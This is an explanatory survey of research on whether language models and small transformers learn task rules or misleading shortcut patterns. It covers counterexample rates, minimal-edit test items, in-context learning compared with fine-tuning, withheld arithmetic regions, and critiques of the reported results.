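A small share of counterexamples can sometimes stop a model from relying on a pattern. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) describes models that used shallow cues, such as shared words, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers added 30,000 examples in which those cues could mislead the models to a training set of 392,702, an increase of about 8%. Most of the models then did very well on a test of whether they relied on the cues. However, the added examples used the same thirty templates as the test, so the models may have learned the templates. The paper does not establish how many counterexamples a model needs.

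Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how counterexamples work during training. They gave small networks strings of +1s and −1s. The correct answer was the product of one group of entries, and the misleading pattern was the product of a smaller, separate group. The networks usually learned the pattern first, and this slowed their learning of the rule.

A short calculation shows by how much. Once a network gives the pattern answer a probability of r, its error is 1 − r on an agreeing item and r on a counterexample. Weighting each error by how common those items are gives r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r, or 2r(1 − r). A network that has learned nothing has an error of ½ on every item. The training signal for the rule therefore shrinks by a factor of

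4r(1 − r)

The signal is 0.84 at a pattern rate of 70%, 0.36 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%, and it stays above zero as long as any counterexamples remain. In experiments with a constant supply of new data, the networks eventually learned the rule perfectly even at 99%. An evaluator who stops training early could therefore mistake slow learning for a lasting preference for the pattern. With a limited dataset, slower learning was associated with worse final results.

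### When a higher pattern rate helps

Chou and Hoang also tested two-layer models, in which a higher pattern rate, surprisingly, often made a run more likely to learn the rule.

One of their four tasks was the odd-or-even task described earlier, using numbers from 0 to 19. The misleading pattern was that the sum is odd when the largest number is odd, and even when it is even. For example, the list 3, 8, 17, 4, 10 is a counterexample because its largest number is odd but its sum, 42, is even. A second task used the first number instead of the largest. The other two tasks asked for the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, and the pattern was the remainder of the first or the largest number.

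Chou and Hoang trained each model on 16,384 items for 15,000 passes through the data and tested it on 2,048 agreeing and 2,048 disagreeing items. A run counted as generalizing if the model got every disagreeing item right in at least one of the checks made every 100 passes. They used 30 seeds for each combination of settings on the four main tasks. The tables give the share of runs that generalized for the smallest and largest models.

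| Odd-or-even tasks | Pattern rate 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number, one layer and one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Largest number, two layers and two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |
| First number, one layer and one head | 3% | 23% | 7% |
| First number, two layers and two heads | 0% | 67% | 77% |

| Remainder-by-3 tasks | Pattern rate 15% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number, one layer and one head | 23% | 37% | 37% |
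| First number, two layers and two heads | 93% | 0% | 90% |
| Largest number, one layer and one head | 27% | 7% | 50% |
| Largest number, two layers and two heads | 27% | 3% | 17% |

The worst rates for the two-layer models were 50% in the first table and 33% in the second. At these rates, the pattern agrees with the rule only as often as it would by chance, so it doesn't help predict the answer. At 15%, the pattern is informative because the answer is usually *not* the remainder it gives. Chou and Hoang conclude that the distance from the chance rate matters more than the rate itself.

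The two-layer models that failed at 50% did not learn the rule, even though the data lacked the planned misleading regularity. They never developed a strong focus on the largest number, so they were not following the pattern.

Chou and Hoang propose that a high pattern rate helps because the model soon gets the agreeing items right, and those items then produce almost no training signal. The counterexamples still produce large errors, so they dominate further learning. A second layer lets the model learn the rule without first giving up the pattern. In the models they highlight, the signal from counterexamples was about 9 to 17 times as strong as the signal from agreeing items at a pattern rate of 90%.

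Most of that imbalance would arise in any model that had settled on the pattern. Chou and Hoang measured the two signals on test sets of equal size, but the training set had nine agreeing items for every counterexample. Training stalls when the total pulls of the two groups cancel, which requires each counterexample to pull about nine times as hard as each agreeing item. The smallest one-layer models had a ratio of 8.8, and none of them generalized. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a ratio of nine is only a lower bound.

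Another possible explanation is that the pattern teaches part of the rule. A model has to represent whether a number is odd or even before it can use the largest number as a shortcut, and it needs the same information to work out the sum. Chou and Hoang's measurements of how well the heads encoded odd and even numbers fit this account. When the two-layer, two-head models were most focused on the largest number, the score averaged 0.80 out of a maximum of 0.87 at a pattern rate of 90%, but only 0.29 at 50%. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the rule and the pattern used separate inputs, so learning the pattern taught no part of the rule. This difference could explain why the two studies suggest opposite effects, but neither tested the explanation directly.

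The benefit was also less stable than it appears in the tables. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs generalized on the largest-number, odd-or-even task at a 90% pattern rate, but 15 of those 21 later fell back almost to following the pattern. With numbers only from 0 to 10, all ten runs of that model generalized at every pattern rate, including 50%. These results do not justify making a training set more misleading as a general remedy.

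### Pattern rates in models that already know some mathematics

Most of the models above started with random parameters. A pretrained language model may have already learned the task rule, which could counteract the effect of a misleading training set. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with school mathematics problems and three Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

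The experiments used two planted patterns. In one, correct answers lay between 1 and 5. For instance, a problem with the answer 20 was changed to ask for the result divided by 20, making the answer 1. In the other, correct solutions contained "the", "number" or "in", while incorrect ones did not. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the models to reproduce correct solutions. DPO and KTO also used incorrect solutions to teach the models which answers to prefer. The table gives accuracy on a wider range of problems, averaged over the three models.

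| Pattern | Method | 10% of data | 90% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from 1 to 5 | SFT | 53.8% | 64.3% |
| Answers from 1 to 5 | KTO | 80.0% | 75.1% |
| Answers from 1 to 5 | DPO | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Certain words | SFT | 55.1% | 56.7% |
| Certain words | KTO | 80.2% | 80.7% |
| Certain words | DPO | 77.5% | 78.1% |

Only KTO with restricted answers lost more than one point. SFT with restricted answers gained more than ten points, and all three models improved. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO can be relatively robust in mathematics.

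However, the scores are weak evidence about whether the models picked up the patterns. A solution can contain "the" and still be correct, so a model could follow the word pattern without losing any accuracy. For the restricted answers, counting how many wrong answers fell between 1 and 5 would be more informative. The added division is also a genuine step in the problem, so the restricted data still taught the models to work out the answer in full. Finally, the study ran each of its 162 combinations of model, dataset, method and rate only once, so it cannot show how much the results depend on the seed.

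### Choosing the rates and the number of runs

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model prefers the rule or the pattern should start with a pattern rate of 100%. The evaluator also needs a control set at the chance rate, to check that the model can learn the rule when the pattern doesn't help. The chance rate is about 50% for balanced yes-or-no answers, but only 19% for the left-to-right pattern in a+b×c with digits from 0 to 9. If the control model fails too, as Chou and Hoang's two-layer models did, errors on items where the rule and the pattern disagree are not evidence of a preference for the pattern.

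To find out how readily the model learns from counterexamples, the evaluator can then make the pattern hold in, for example, 99%, 90% and 70% of items, keeping the total number of items the same. It helps to report the number of counterexamples as well as the percentage, because 1% of a 16,384-item set is 164 items, but 1% of a 1,600-item set is only 16. A second series with a larger training set can show whether the number or the share of counterexamples matters more. The counterexamples should otherwise look like the items that fit the pattern. If they are all longer, for example, the model can learn to follow the pattern except on long problems. Vompa and Tammet's method of editing problems into near-copies with the opposite answer helps to avoid this.

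The evaluator should fix the length of training in advance, make it long enough for models that learn the rule slowly, and report the final score alongside the best one. Otherwise, a model that learns the rule briefly and then loses it could appear to have learned it for good.

The number of seeds depends on how rare an outcome the evaluator wants to detect. If a share p of runs would learn the rule, the probability that n runs all fail to do so is

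(1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 10% chance of showing the outcome, five runs will all miss it 59% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29 runs. If the chance is 50%, five runs are enough. A reasonable plan is to use about ten seeds to explore a range of rates at which the pattern holds, then 30 at the rates on which the conclusion depends. Each seed should change both the initial parameters and the data order, and the report should give every run's score as well as the average.

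Thirty runs of a large model may cost too much, but relying on a single fine-tuning run is risky. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), results from fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed varied roughly twice as much as the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test items. If an evaluator can afford only three runs and all of them follow the rule, a third of all runs could still follow the pattern, because at that rate three runs would miss it about 30% of the time.

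## Breaking the pattern in the test items

A good way to make test items that break the misleading pattern is to take an item that fits it and change as little as possible. If the model gets the original item right and the changed one wrong, few differences between them could explain the error.

### Changing one digit

Take another expression with a zero factor:

(3+2) + (4−1+5−8) × (23−54+2) = 5

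The middle bracket is 0 and the last is −29. Changing the 8 to a 7 makes the middle bracket 1, so the correct answer becomes 5 − 29 = −24. The pattern answer, the sum of the first bracket, is still 5.

More generally, call the first bracket A and the last bracket C. Changing the middle bracket from 0 to d changes the correct answer from A to A + dC and leaves the pattern answer at A. The two answers differ as long as neither d nor C is zero. Setting d to 1 or −1 avoids a real multiplication, and keeping C small helps keep the correct answer within the range of the training answers. The −24 above is a poor choice because, if every training answer was the sum of two digits, a model may have learned never to give a negative answer. It would then get this item wrong whatever it had learned about zeros. With (6−3+2) as the last bracket, the correct answer after the edit would be 10.

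A program should recompute both answers after every edit, because slips are easy to make. In an illustration of the pattern, Yin and colleagues print 4−1+5−6 as the term that equals zero, but it equals 2. With the other two brackets as above, the whole expression would equal −53, making it a counterexample to the pattern.

A second change, in the first bracket, separates a model that follows the pattern from one that recalls the original item from training:

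| Change | Edited brackets | Task rule | Pattern | Recalling the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3+2), (4−1+5−8) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Digits change, zero stays | (3+2), (4−1+6−9) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First bracket only | (3+4), (4−1+5−8) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Middle bracket only | (3+2), (4−1+5−7) | −24 | 5 | 5 |
| Both brackets | (3+4), (4−1+5−7) | −22 | 7 | 5 |

Only the last row gives three different answers. The second row is a check, because a model that fails on it is reacting to unfamiliar digits, not to the missing zero.

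Small edits also work for written logic problems. In *RobustLR*, Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) made minimal logical changes to sets of facts and rules in English, and found that models trained on deductive reasoning did not respond consistently to the changes. The models were RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3, all now old, and they had the most trouble with negation.

### Four kinds of boolean item

In boolean formulas, breaking one pattern can easily create another. Suppose the pattern is that the answer matches the last value in the formula. A test item that breaks this pattern is either a true formula that ends in False or a false formula that ends in True. If every formula has the form "A and B" or "A or B", the true ones always use "or" and the false ones always use "and". A model that answers True to every "or" and False to every "and" would score 100% on these items without evaluating the formulas.

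There is some evidence that language models learn spurious regularities. In *Empower Nested Boolean Logic via Self-Supervised Curriculum Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built chains of statements in which each one says whether an earlier one is true or false, and asked about the last. They used equal numbers of True and False answers, and made the words "true" and "false" equally common under both. Yet DeBERTa, a small language model of the time, did better when the chains also contained "and" and "or", which should have made them harder. Wu and colleagues suspect that it had learned that "and" usually means False and "or" usually means True. The 2023 version of ChatGPT did worse when these words were added, and seemed not to use the shortcut.

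Putting some of the formulas inside "not (...)" helps here too. Two values, two operators and an optional "not" give sixteen formulas, which fall into four cells according to the correct answer and the pattern answer. T and F stand for True and False:

| Correct answer | Pattern answer | Plain formulas | Formulas inside "not" | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | T and T, T or T, F or T | not (F and T) | training and test |
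| False | False | T and F, F and F, F or F | not (T or F) | training and test |
| True | False | T or F | not (T and F), not (F and F), not (F or F) | test only |
| False | True | F and T | not (T and T), not (T or T), not (F or T) | test only |

An evaluator can make as many items as needed, including new ones for the test, by replacing the first value with a longer formula equal to it.

Each cell contains two formulas with "and" and two with "or", and the first value is True in two of them and False in the other two. In the training cells, the last value always predicts the answer, but the operator, the first value and the presence of "not" do not predict it individually.

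A model that follows the pattern gets everything right in the first two cells and everything wrong in the others. A model that always answers True is right only in the first and third cells. Its average over the two test-only cells is 50%, the same as guessing, so the evaluator has to report the four scores separately. The operator shortcut also scores 50% in every cell. A version of it that reverses its answer when the formula starts with "not" scores 75% in every cell, so a uniform score of about 75% suggests that the model may be using this shortcut.

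If an item has only two possible answers and the rule and the pattern disagree on it, every wrong answer matches the pattern, even when the model just made a slip. A score far below 50% in both test-only cells is therefore the evidence that the model follows the pattern.

### In-context learning against fine-tuning

In a paper published in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2024, Yin and colleagues used broken patterns to compare learning from examples in a prompt with learning from fine-tuning. They claim that models pick up "implicit patterns" much better from examples in a prompt.

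An item has an implicit pattern if a solver can find the answer either by brute force or by spotting a regularity that saves most of the work. If f is the brute-force procedure and g is the shortcut, then f(x) = g(x) for every item x with the pattern, and g takes fewer steps. This definition covers both valid simplifications and false rules.

The study has four tasks. In the expression task, one factor of a product is zero. In the boolean task, the formulas contain segments that are always true or always false, which a solver can skip. The relation task describes a complicated set of relations between entities, such as which is larger or which can be reached from which, but its questions are always about the same entities, whose relations are fairly simple. The fourth task is reading code.

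The seven models were three sizes of Qwen1.5, GPTNeo-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, Yi-6B and Mistral-7B. They had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned them on 1,600 examples, showing each example once in batches of eight, so training lasted 200 steps. For in-context learning, they put up to 32 solved examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on items where the pattern holds, averaged over the seven models.

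| Task | No training or examples | Fine-tuning | In-context learning | Models that did better in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions | 27.3% | 74.7% | 59.3% | 3 of 7 |
| Code | 37.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% | 7 of 7 |
| Relations | 36.3% | 48.5% | 66.3% | 7 of 7 |
| Boolean formulas | 58.5% | 56.5% | 68.4% | 7 of 7 |

In-context learning clearly beats fine-tuning on three tasks but loses to it on expressions, the task closest to ordinary arithmetic. Fine-tuning led there by 21 to 40 points in four of the seven models, although the paper describes its advantage as slight and confined to the Qwen models. The largest gap was in Yi-6B, which scored 88.2% after fine-tuning and 48.2% in context. In-context examples lowered Qwen1.5-7B's score from 78.0% to 67.9%.

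Some other figures in the paper are inconsistent. The expression score for Qwen1.5-1.8B before any training is 16.2% in one table and 27.5% in two others. According to the abstract, fine-tuning used thousands of times more examples than in-context learning, but 1,600 is only 50 times 32. The preprint had not been revised as of August 2025.

These scores are all clean accuracy, so they can't show whether a model learned the rule or the pattern. Misleading accuracy could, but the main results give it only as points on a scatter plot. The plot's legend labels both sets of points for the four smallest models as fine-tuned. Yin and colleagues conclude that in-context learning exploits the patterns without harming general reasoning.

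Yin and colleagues scored the broken expressions only as right or wrong and did not count the answers that followed the pattern, so even exact figures would not show whether those expressions were simply harder.

### Was the fine-tuning good enough?

The fine-tuning may have been too short. In a run with Qwen1.5-1.8B, the loss and accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, and Yin and colleagues took this as a sign that more training would add little. But a single pass through the data can't show what several passes would do. The boolean results also look more like poor training than a limit of fine-tuning, since Qwen1.5-7B fell from 71.9% before fine-tuning to 41.7% after it.

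Fine-tuning methods that train far fewer parameters did much worse on expressions. LoRA, the best known of them, reached 46.5% with Qwen1.5-1.8B, compared with 89.9% when all the parameters were trained. The settings may also contribute to this gap, because LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning and the comparison kept the earlier settings.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, cite the single pass as an example of suboptimal fine-tuning. They compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models had to learn artificial languages, each a set of symbol strings that follow an invented grammar. Both methods used the same example strings, numbering from 1 to 1,024. Fine-tuning ran for up to 50 passes, the prompts repeated their examples up to 16 times,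 and they compared the best result from each method.

A model passed the test if it gave valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Some invalid strings came from adding, removing or replacing a few symbols in valid ones, and a parser checked that each edited string broke the grammar. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the training language, though a few models came close with in-context learning. On related languages with different grammars, the two methods did equally well. In-context learning also depended much more on the model and on which symbols the language used.

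This undermines the general claim that models learn regularities better from prompts than from fine-tuning. It doesn't show which method is more likely to lead them to learn a misleading pattern, because the languages contained no other pattern that models could have learned instead of the grammar.

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested mainly Llama3-8B on pairs of whole numbers below 100. Each pair had one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud", and a straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the two labels. Fine-tuning and in-context learning reached similar accuracy on new pairs when the model was given the same examples in the same order.

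Their errors differed, however. In context, the model tended to label pairs by which number was larger, which shifted its boundary towards the diagonal of the grid. This shift was smaller with fine-tuning. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the next label in the sequence. It did this even for pairs that had appeared in the prompt with the other label. This happened in all ten sets of examples. Longer repeating sequences of labels had little or no effect.

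An evaluator who alternates True and False examples to keep a prompt balanced could therefore introduce a second misleading pattern by accident. Shuffling the examples avoids this, and testing several orders shows whether any effect of order remains.

### Unfamiliar items and the 0.1% scores

Yin and colleagues also tested Qwen1.5-1.8B on items from outside the training distribution. The training expressions, for example, had at most ten terms. The pattern still holds in the new items, so these items test whether the model can apply what it learned to new kinds of problem, but not whether it learned the rule or the pattern.

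| Method and examples | Test items | Expressions | Code | Relations | Boolean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, ordinary | ordinary | 89.9% | 53.7% | 21.3% | 66.3% |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary | unfamiliar | 32.1% | 34.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning, unfamiliar | unfamiliar | 88.2% | 42.7% | 11.3% | 12.4% |
| In context, ordinary | ordinary | 63.4% | 58.2% | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| In context, ordinary | unfamiliar | 34.5% | 44.2% | 12.3% | 24.7% |
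| In context, unfamiliar | unfamiliar | 62.3% | 51.7% | 34.5% | 71.4% |

On expressions, the two methods score almost the same when only the test items are unfamiliar. Yin and colleagues write that in-context learning performs fairly well here compared with the untrained model. But on the other three tasks, in-context learning scores lower on unfamiliar items than the untrained model does on ordinary ones (54.3%, 20.1% and 66.3%).

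The boolean score of 0.1% probably doesn't measure reasoning. If the answers are True and False, a model that has learned nothing gets about half of them right. To get nearly all of them wrong, it would have to reverse True and False consistently or give answers that the scoring program couldn't read. A fault in the labels or the answer format is a more likely cause than a failure of logic. The relation task has the same score, and its results before training are also odd. Three of the seven models scored between 20.1% and 20.5% and the other four between 48.0% and 48.8%, as if the models in each group gave the same answer to every question. The relation and boolean columns are therefore not a sound basis for any conclusion.

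Yang and colleagues give a clearer example of why testing on harder or longer problems cannot replace breaking the pattern. They trained small transformers to evaluate expressions by writing out every step. Accuracy was 99.6% when the working was 0.5 to 1 times the maximum training length, but 24.5% when it was 1.25 to 1.5 times that length. They point out that these errors do not show what the model had learned, so they planted patterns and then broke them to find out.

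### The circuit-shift explanation

To explain why in-context learning did better overall, Yin and colleagues examined the circuit GPTNeo-1.3B used for the expression task, meaning the set of components that together carry it out. They disrupted parts of the network's activity by feeding in corrupted input, measured how much the output changed, and ranked the components by the size of this change. They then compared the top six attention heads and top three feed-forward layers (which process each position separately) with those of the model before it had any training or examples.

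After fine-tuning, one of the six heads was new and the three layers were the same. With 32 examples in the prompt, they report six new heads and two new layers. As a control, they gave the model a prompt whose examples had no implicit pattern. Only two heads and no layers were new in that case, so a long prompt alone doesn't explain the change. They call the change a circuit shift and argue that in-context learning does better because it more thoroughly changes how the model solves the problem.

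The count of six new heads is a small mistake, since head 12 in layer 17 appears in both printed lists and only five were new. The larger problem is that ranking components shows which ones matter to the output, but not what they compute. The new heads could be checking for a zero, ignoring the product every time, or copying something from the prompt.

The choice of model also makes this a weak test. GPTNeo-1.3B is one of the three models that did better on expressions in context than after fine-tuning, scoring 55.6% in context and 46.6% after fine-tuning. Yi-6B would have been more informative because it was 40 points more accurate after fine-tuning. If its circuits also shifted more in context, the size of the shift could not explain accuracy.

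### Breaking a pattern without adding work

Several newer datasets contain matched items with and without a shortcut. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 4,800 multiple-choice arithmetic items in sets of three. Each set has one item with a strong shortcut, one with a weak shortcut and a control with no useful shortcut. All three use the same template and have the same number of digits. For example, 98×34 is easy to compute as 100×34 minus 2×34, and its control is 47×40.

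A shared template doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, though. Many people would find 47×40 the easier of the two, because it is 47×4 with a zero added. This affects one of Zhuang and colleagues' main results. They asked models whether each problem could be solved much faster with mental arithmetic or a clever observation. GPT-4o-mini answered yes to every control, which the study counts as an error, but yes is a defensible answer for 47×40. The accuracy results are more convincing. A prompt that encouraged estimation and easy calculations left Qwen3-8B's accuracy almost unchanged on strong-shortcut items but lowered it by 8 to 10 points on the other two kinds. GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model, gained about as much on the controls as on the shortcut items. None of the five models tested was still a leading model by 2026.

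*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and selects test items that allow a shortcut. Its models compute (a−b)×c modulo N, writing a−b first. The last step is much easier when c is 0, 2 or N/2. If c is 0, for example, the answer is 0 whatever a−b is. Throughout training, the paper's measure of reasoning faithfulness was lower on these items than on the full test set, which suggests that the models skipped the written step more often. Because the shortcuts are valid, the comparison shows when a model saves work but doesn't test whether it has learned a false rule.

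The difficulty problem has a neater solution, which is to make the agreeing items as much work as the disagreeing ones. Consider

(3+2) + 4×6 − 24 = 5

If the last number always cancels the product in training, as 24 cancels 4×6, a model can answer by adding up the first bracket. Changing 24 to 21 makes the correct answer 8, while the pattern still gives 5. Both versions need the same multiplication and the same number of additions and subtractions. A solver has to work out 4×6 to know whether the last two terms cancel, so ignoring them is a false rule rather than a valid simplification.

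Yang and colleagues built several of their patterns in this way. In one, the model first works out a long sub-expression with the value z and then computes

z⁴ + y

keeping only the last digit. In training, y is always the last digit of z − z⁴, so the answer is z. If z is 3, for example, z⁴ is 81, which leaves 1, and y is 2. At test, y takes a new value, such as 7, so the correct answer is 8 while the pattern answer is still 3. The model has to do the same sum in both cases. A new digit picked at random would restore the old answer one time in ten, so an evaluator should check for this and pick again.

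The experiment compares two kinds of model trained on the same expressions. One has access to all of its earlier working, including z. The other has access only to the current step and the results passed up to it. At the last step it receives z⁴ but not z, and it cannot recover z because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all have fourth powers ending in 1. The table gives the results on 300 disagreeing items for each of six planted patterns.

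| What matched the answer in training | Accuracy, all working visible | Pattern answers, all working visible | Accuracy, one step visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value z | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number computed partway and then discarded | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| The sum of the first three intermediate results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| The sum of the last three intermediate results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
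| The sum of the positions where a result was 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer came at an odd or even position | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The table shows only the last digit of each sum. The models that saw all their working scored at least 99.7% on new items where the pattern still held.

This is much stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy alone. When the answer is a digit, a random error would match the pattern answer only about one time in nine, but these models gave the pattern answer on 70% to 99% of the items. The last row adds less evidence because its questions have yes-or-no answers, so its two percentages must add up to 100% if every answer is valid. The high scores in the final column show that the disagreeing items were not too hard for a network of this size.

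The networks had six layers and about 11 million parameters, and they could not do arithmetic before training, so the percentages are weak evidence about large pretrained models. Also, the patterns are in the model's own working, so someone who inspects only the problems and answers would miss them.

Yang and colleagues discarded two kinds of design. In one, the information visible at the final step did not determine the answer, so the one-step model could fail even though it had no shortcut to follow. In the other, each value of z produced a different visible number, which let the one-step model learn the shortcut too.

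## Withholding a region of problems from training

An evaluator can test whether a model follows a pattern by breaking that pattern in the test items. To test whether the model relies on memorised problems similar to the test items, the evaluator can instead remove those problems from training and leave the test items unchanged.

A random split rarely leaves a test problem without close neighbours in the training set. On a grid of all sums a+b, 50+50 has eight neighbours, such as 49+50 and 51+51. If a random 70% of the grid goes into training, the chance that all eight are missing is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. A model could therefore answer almost any test problem by adjusting a remembered answer, for example by adding 1 to the answer for 49+50. Withholding a whole block of the grid prevents this for problems deep inside the block. A model that has learned to add should do just as well there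 as anywhere else.

### Leave-square-out

Hu and colleagues call this method leave-square-out. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. List all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
2. Remove the 441 sums in which both numbers are between 40 and 60, a 21×21 square.
3. Fine-tune GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on the remaining 9,559 sums for 100 passes.
4. Sample ten answers to each problem and record the accuracy at every point on the grid.
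5. As a control, fine-tune the same model on a random 70% of the sums and test it on the rest.

The control model got every test sum right. The other model did well near the edges of the square but failed towards the middle, leaving what Hu and colleagues call a "hole". The centre of the square, 50+50, is 11 steps from the nearest training problem.

Neither a lack of data nor unfamiliar numbers can explain the hole. This model had more training sums than the control, and every number from 40 to 60 was still paired with 79 different numbers in training. The hole also remained when Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with extra copies of the problems containing those numbers, to even out how often each number appeared.

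Holes also appeared when they moved the square and when they used four other tasks, including addition in base 9 and a word problem about chickens and rabbits. The holes persisted when they extended the numbers up to 499 and enlarged the square in proportion, which gave the model 25 times as many problems.

The size of the square mattered much more. With both numbers between 45 and 55, GPT-2 got every withheld sum right, but accuracy fell as the square grew. GPT-2-medium, which has 355 million parameters, generally did better than GPT-2 on the larger squares but slightly worse on the smallest. The drop in accuracy is consistent with models that can use remembered answers to solve nearby sums but not distant ones.

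Hu and colleagues also applied the method to addition modulo a fixed number (where only the remainder counts), a well-known case in which small transformers can learn an exact procedure. When trained for long enough, they can learn to represent numbers as angles and add the angles. These networks reach 100% accuracy with a random split, but all five that Hu and colleagues trained with a square withheld had holes. Even a network that can learn an exact procedure may therefore need examples from every part of the grid to learn it.

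### What the failure on 47+48 shows

Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to write out the addition column by column before answering. This greatly improved accuracy on the larger squares and changed the shape of the region where the model failed. With the 21×21 square, the model failed almost completely in two triangles and succeeded elsewhere.

One triangle contains 47+48. The units give 7+8 = 15, so the model writes 5 and carries 1, which makes the tens column 4+4+1. That step never occurs in training, because every sum with a 4 in both tens places lies inside the square. The model could still answer 42+43, which needs only 4+4 in the tens column. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model repeats steps from its training and cannot generalize them.

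Whether this counts as lacking a rule depends on what the rule is. If column addition is a lookup table indexed by two digits and a carry, the table has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. The square completely removes four of them: 4+4+1, 4+5+1, 5+4+1 and 5+5+1. A model that had learned the other 196 perfectly and looked up every step would fail on 47+48, which needs 4+4+1. Hu and colleagues' definition of rule-following allows for such a table as long as the training data can cover it, but here the data did not cover it.

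But if the rule is "add the two digits, then add any carry", the training data contains everything needed to learn it. The data includes 4+4 = 8 in the units column and many examples of a carry raising a total by one, which a person could combine to get 9. The failure on 47+48 therefore shows that the model had not learned this more general rule, though it may have learned a rule made up of separate facts.

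Two other results are harder to explain by missing facts. One involves the larger triangle, which lies along the line where sums reach 100 and so should include sums such as 52+53. The step 5+5 does occur in training, in the units column, and many other sums carry from the tens into the hundreds. The other involves the smaller square, from 45 to 55, where models that wrote out their steps did worse than models that answered directly. Missing steps cannot explain those errors, because all 200 steps remain in training. For example, 43+48 is outside the square and uses 4+4+1.

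An evaluator testing for a rule should therefore list the basic steps the rule requires and check that each one still appears in the training problems after the region is removed. The program that builds the square can run this check in the same pass.

### Models that already know some arithmetic

The evidence for memorisation is weaker in larger, pretrained models. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, on base-9 addition. Starting from random parameters, it scored 30.2% inside the withheld square, compared with 92% when the withheld problems were chosen at random. When they fine-tuned the pretrained version instead, accuracy was not obviously lower inside the square. It dropped along diagonal bands that ran through both the square and the training region.

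They then replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1+8 = 10 became B+I = BA. The model again did poorly on the withheld problems, although it learned the training problems almost perfectly. Pretraining had evidently helped the model add digits, but had not given it a procedure that it could transfer to new symbols.

GPT-3.5 did better still. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on base-9 addition, withholding a square that covered 18.5% of the problems. It got 97.5% of the withheld problems right, compared with almost 100% under a random split. They take the remaining gap as evidence that the model relies on neighbouring problems, and the clustering of errors in part of the square gives this some support. But most of the problems it answered correctly were far from any fine-tuning example, so recalling close neighbours does not explain most of its success. Their claim that transformers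 do arithmetic from similar cases fits GPT-2 much better.

An evaluator can withhold problems from the fine-tuning data but not from the pretraining data. A pretrained model's failure on the withheld region is therefore more informative than its success, since it may have learned to solve those problems in pretraining. Using unfamiliar symbols makes this less likely but also makes the task harder, so the control needs the same symbols.

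### Rule-following fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues suspected that worked examples show a model what to write but not why. They proposed rule-following fine-tuning, which puts the rule in the prompt, usually as a short Python program for adding numbers digit by digit. The model learns to quote the line of code it is using at each step, execute it and update the variables.

They trained models on sums of one to five digits and tested them on longer ones. Llama-2-7B scored about 90% on nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% when it was trained on ordinary written-out steps. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to score over 95% on 12-digit sums. Most of the remaining errors were copying mistakes. In one case, a model removed the last two digits from a list of seven when it should have removed only the last one.

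These scores rule out, over the range tested, the possibility that the models add correctly only up to the training length. They don't show that the models worked out a rule from examples, because the researchers supplied the rule. They also don't show how the same models add when they answer directly.

It is also unclear how much the program in the prompt contributed. When Hu and colleagues removed it but kept the quotations in the output, accuracy did not fall significantly and sometimes rose. Removing the quotations lowered accuracy the most. The benefit therefore seems to come from training the model to write down what each step does, so it does not have to infer, for instance, that the third number in "7+6+0" is a carry.

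### Recovering a rule entry that training never showed

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) describes a test in which the training examples most similar to a withheld one always give the wrong answer. It uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells containing 0 or 1 that all change together according to a fixed rule. In the main case, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and the two beside it contain 1, and 0 otherwise.

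Gray hid one of the eight possible triples by giving the model no feedback wherever it occurred. Suppose the hidden triple is 110, which produces 0. Changing any one digit gives 010, 100 or 111, which all produce 1, so a model that copied the closest known case would be wrong every time.

The training data nevertheless contain indirect evidence about the hidden output. The model predicts four successive rows and uses its own predictions for one row to work out the next. If it gets the hidden triple wrong, it will also get nearby cells wrong in the following row, where it does receive feedback. Using an equation solver, Gray confirmed that two rows are enough to determine all the hidden outputs, although one row determines none.

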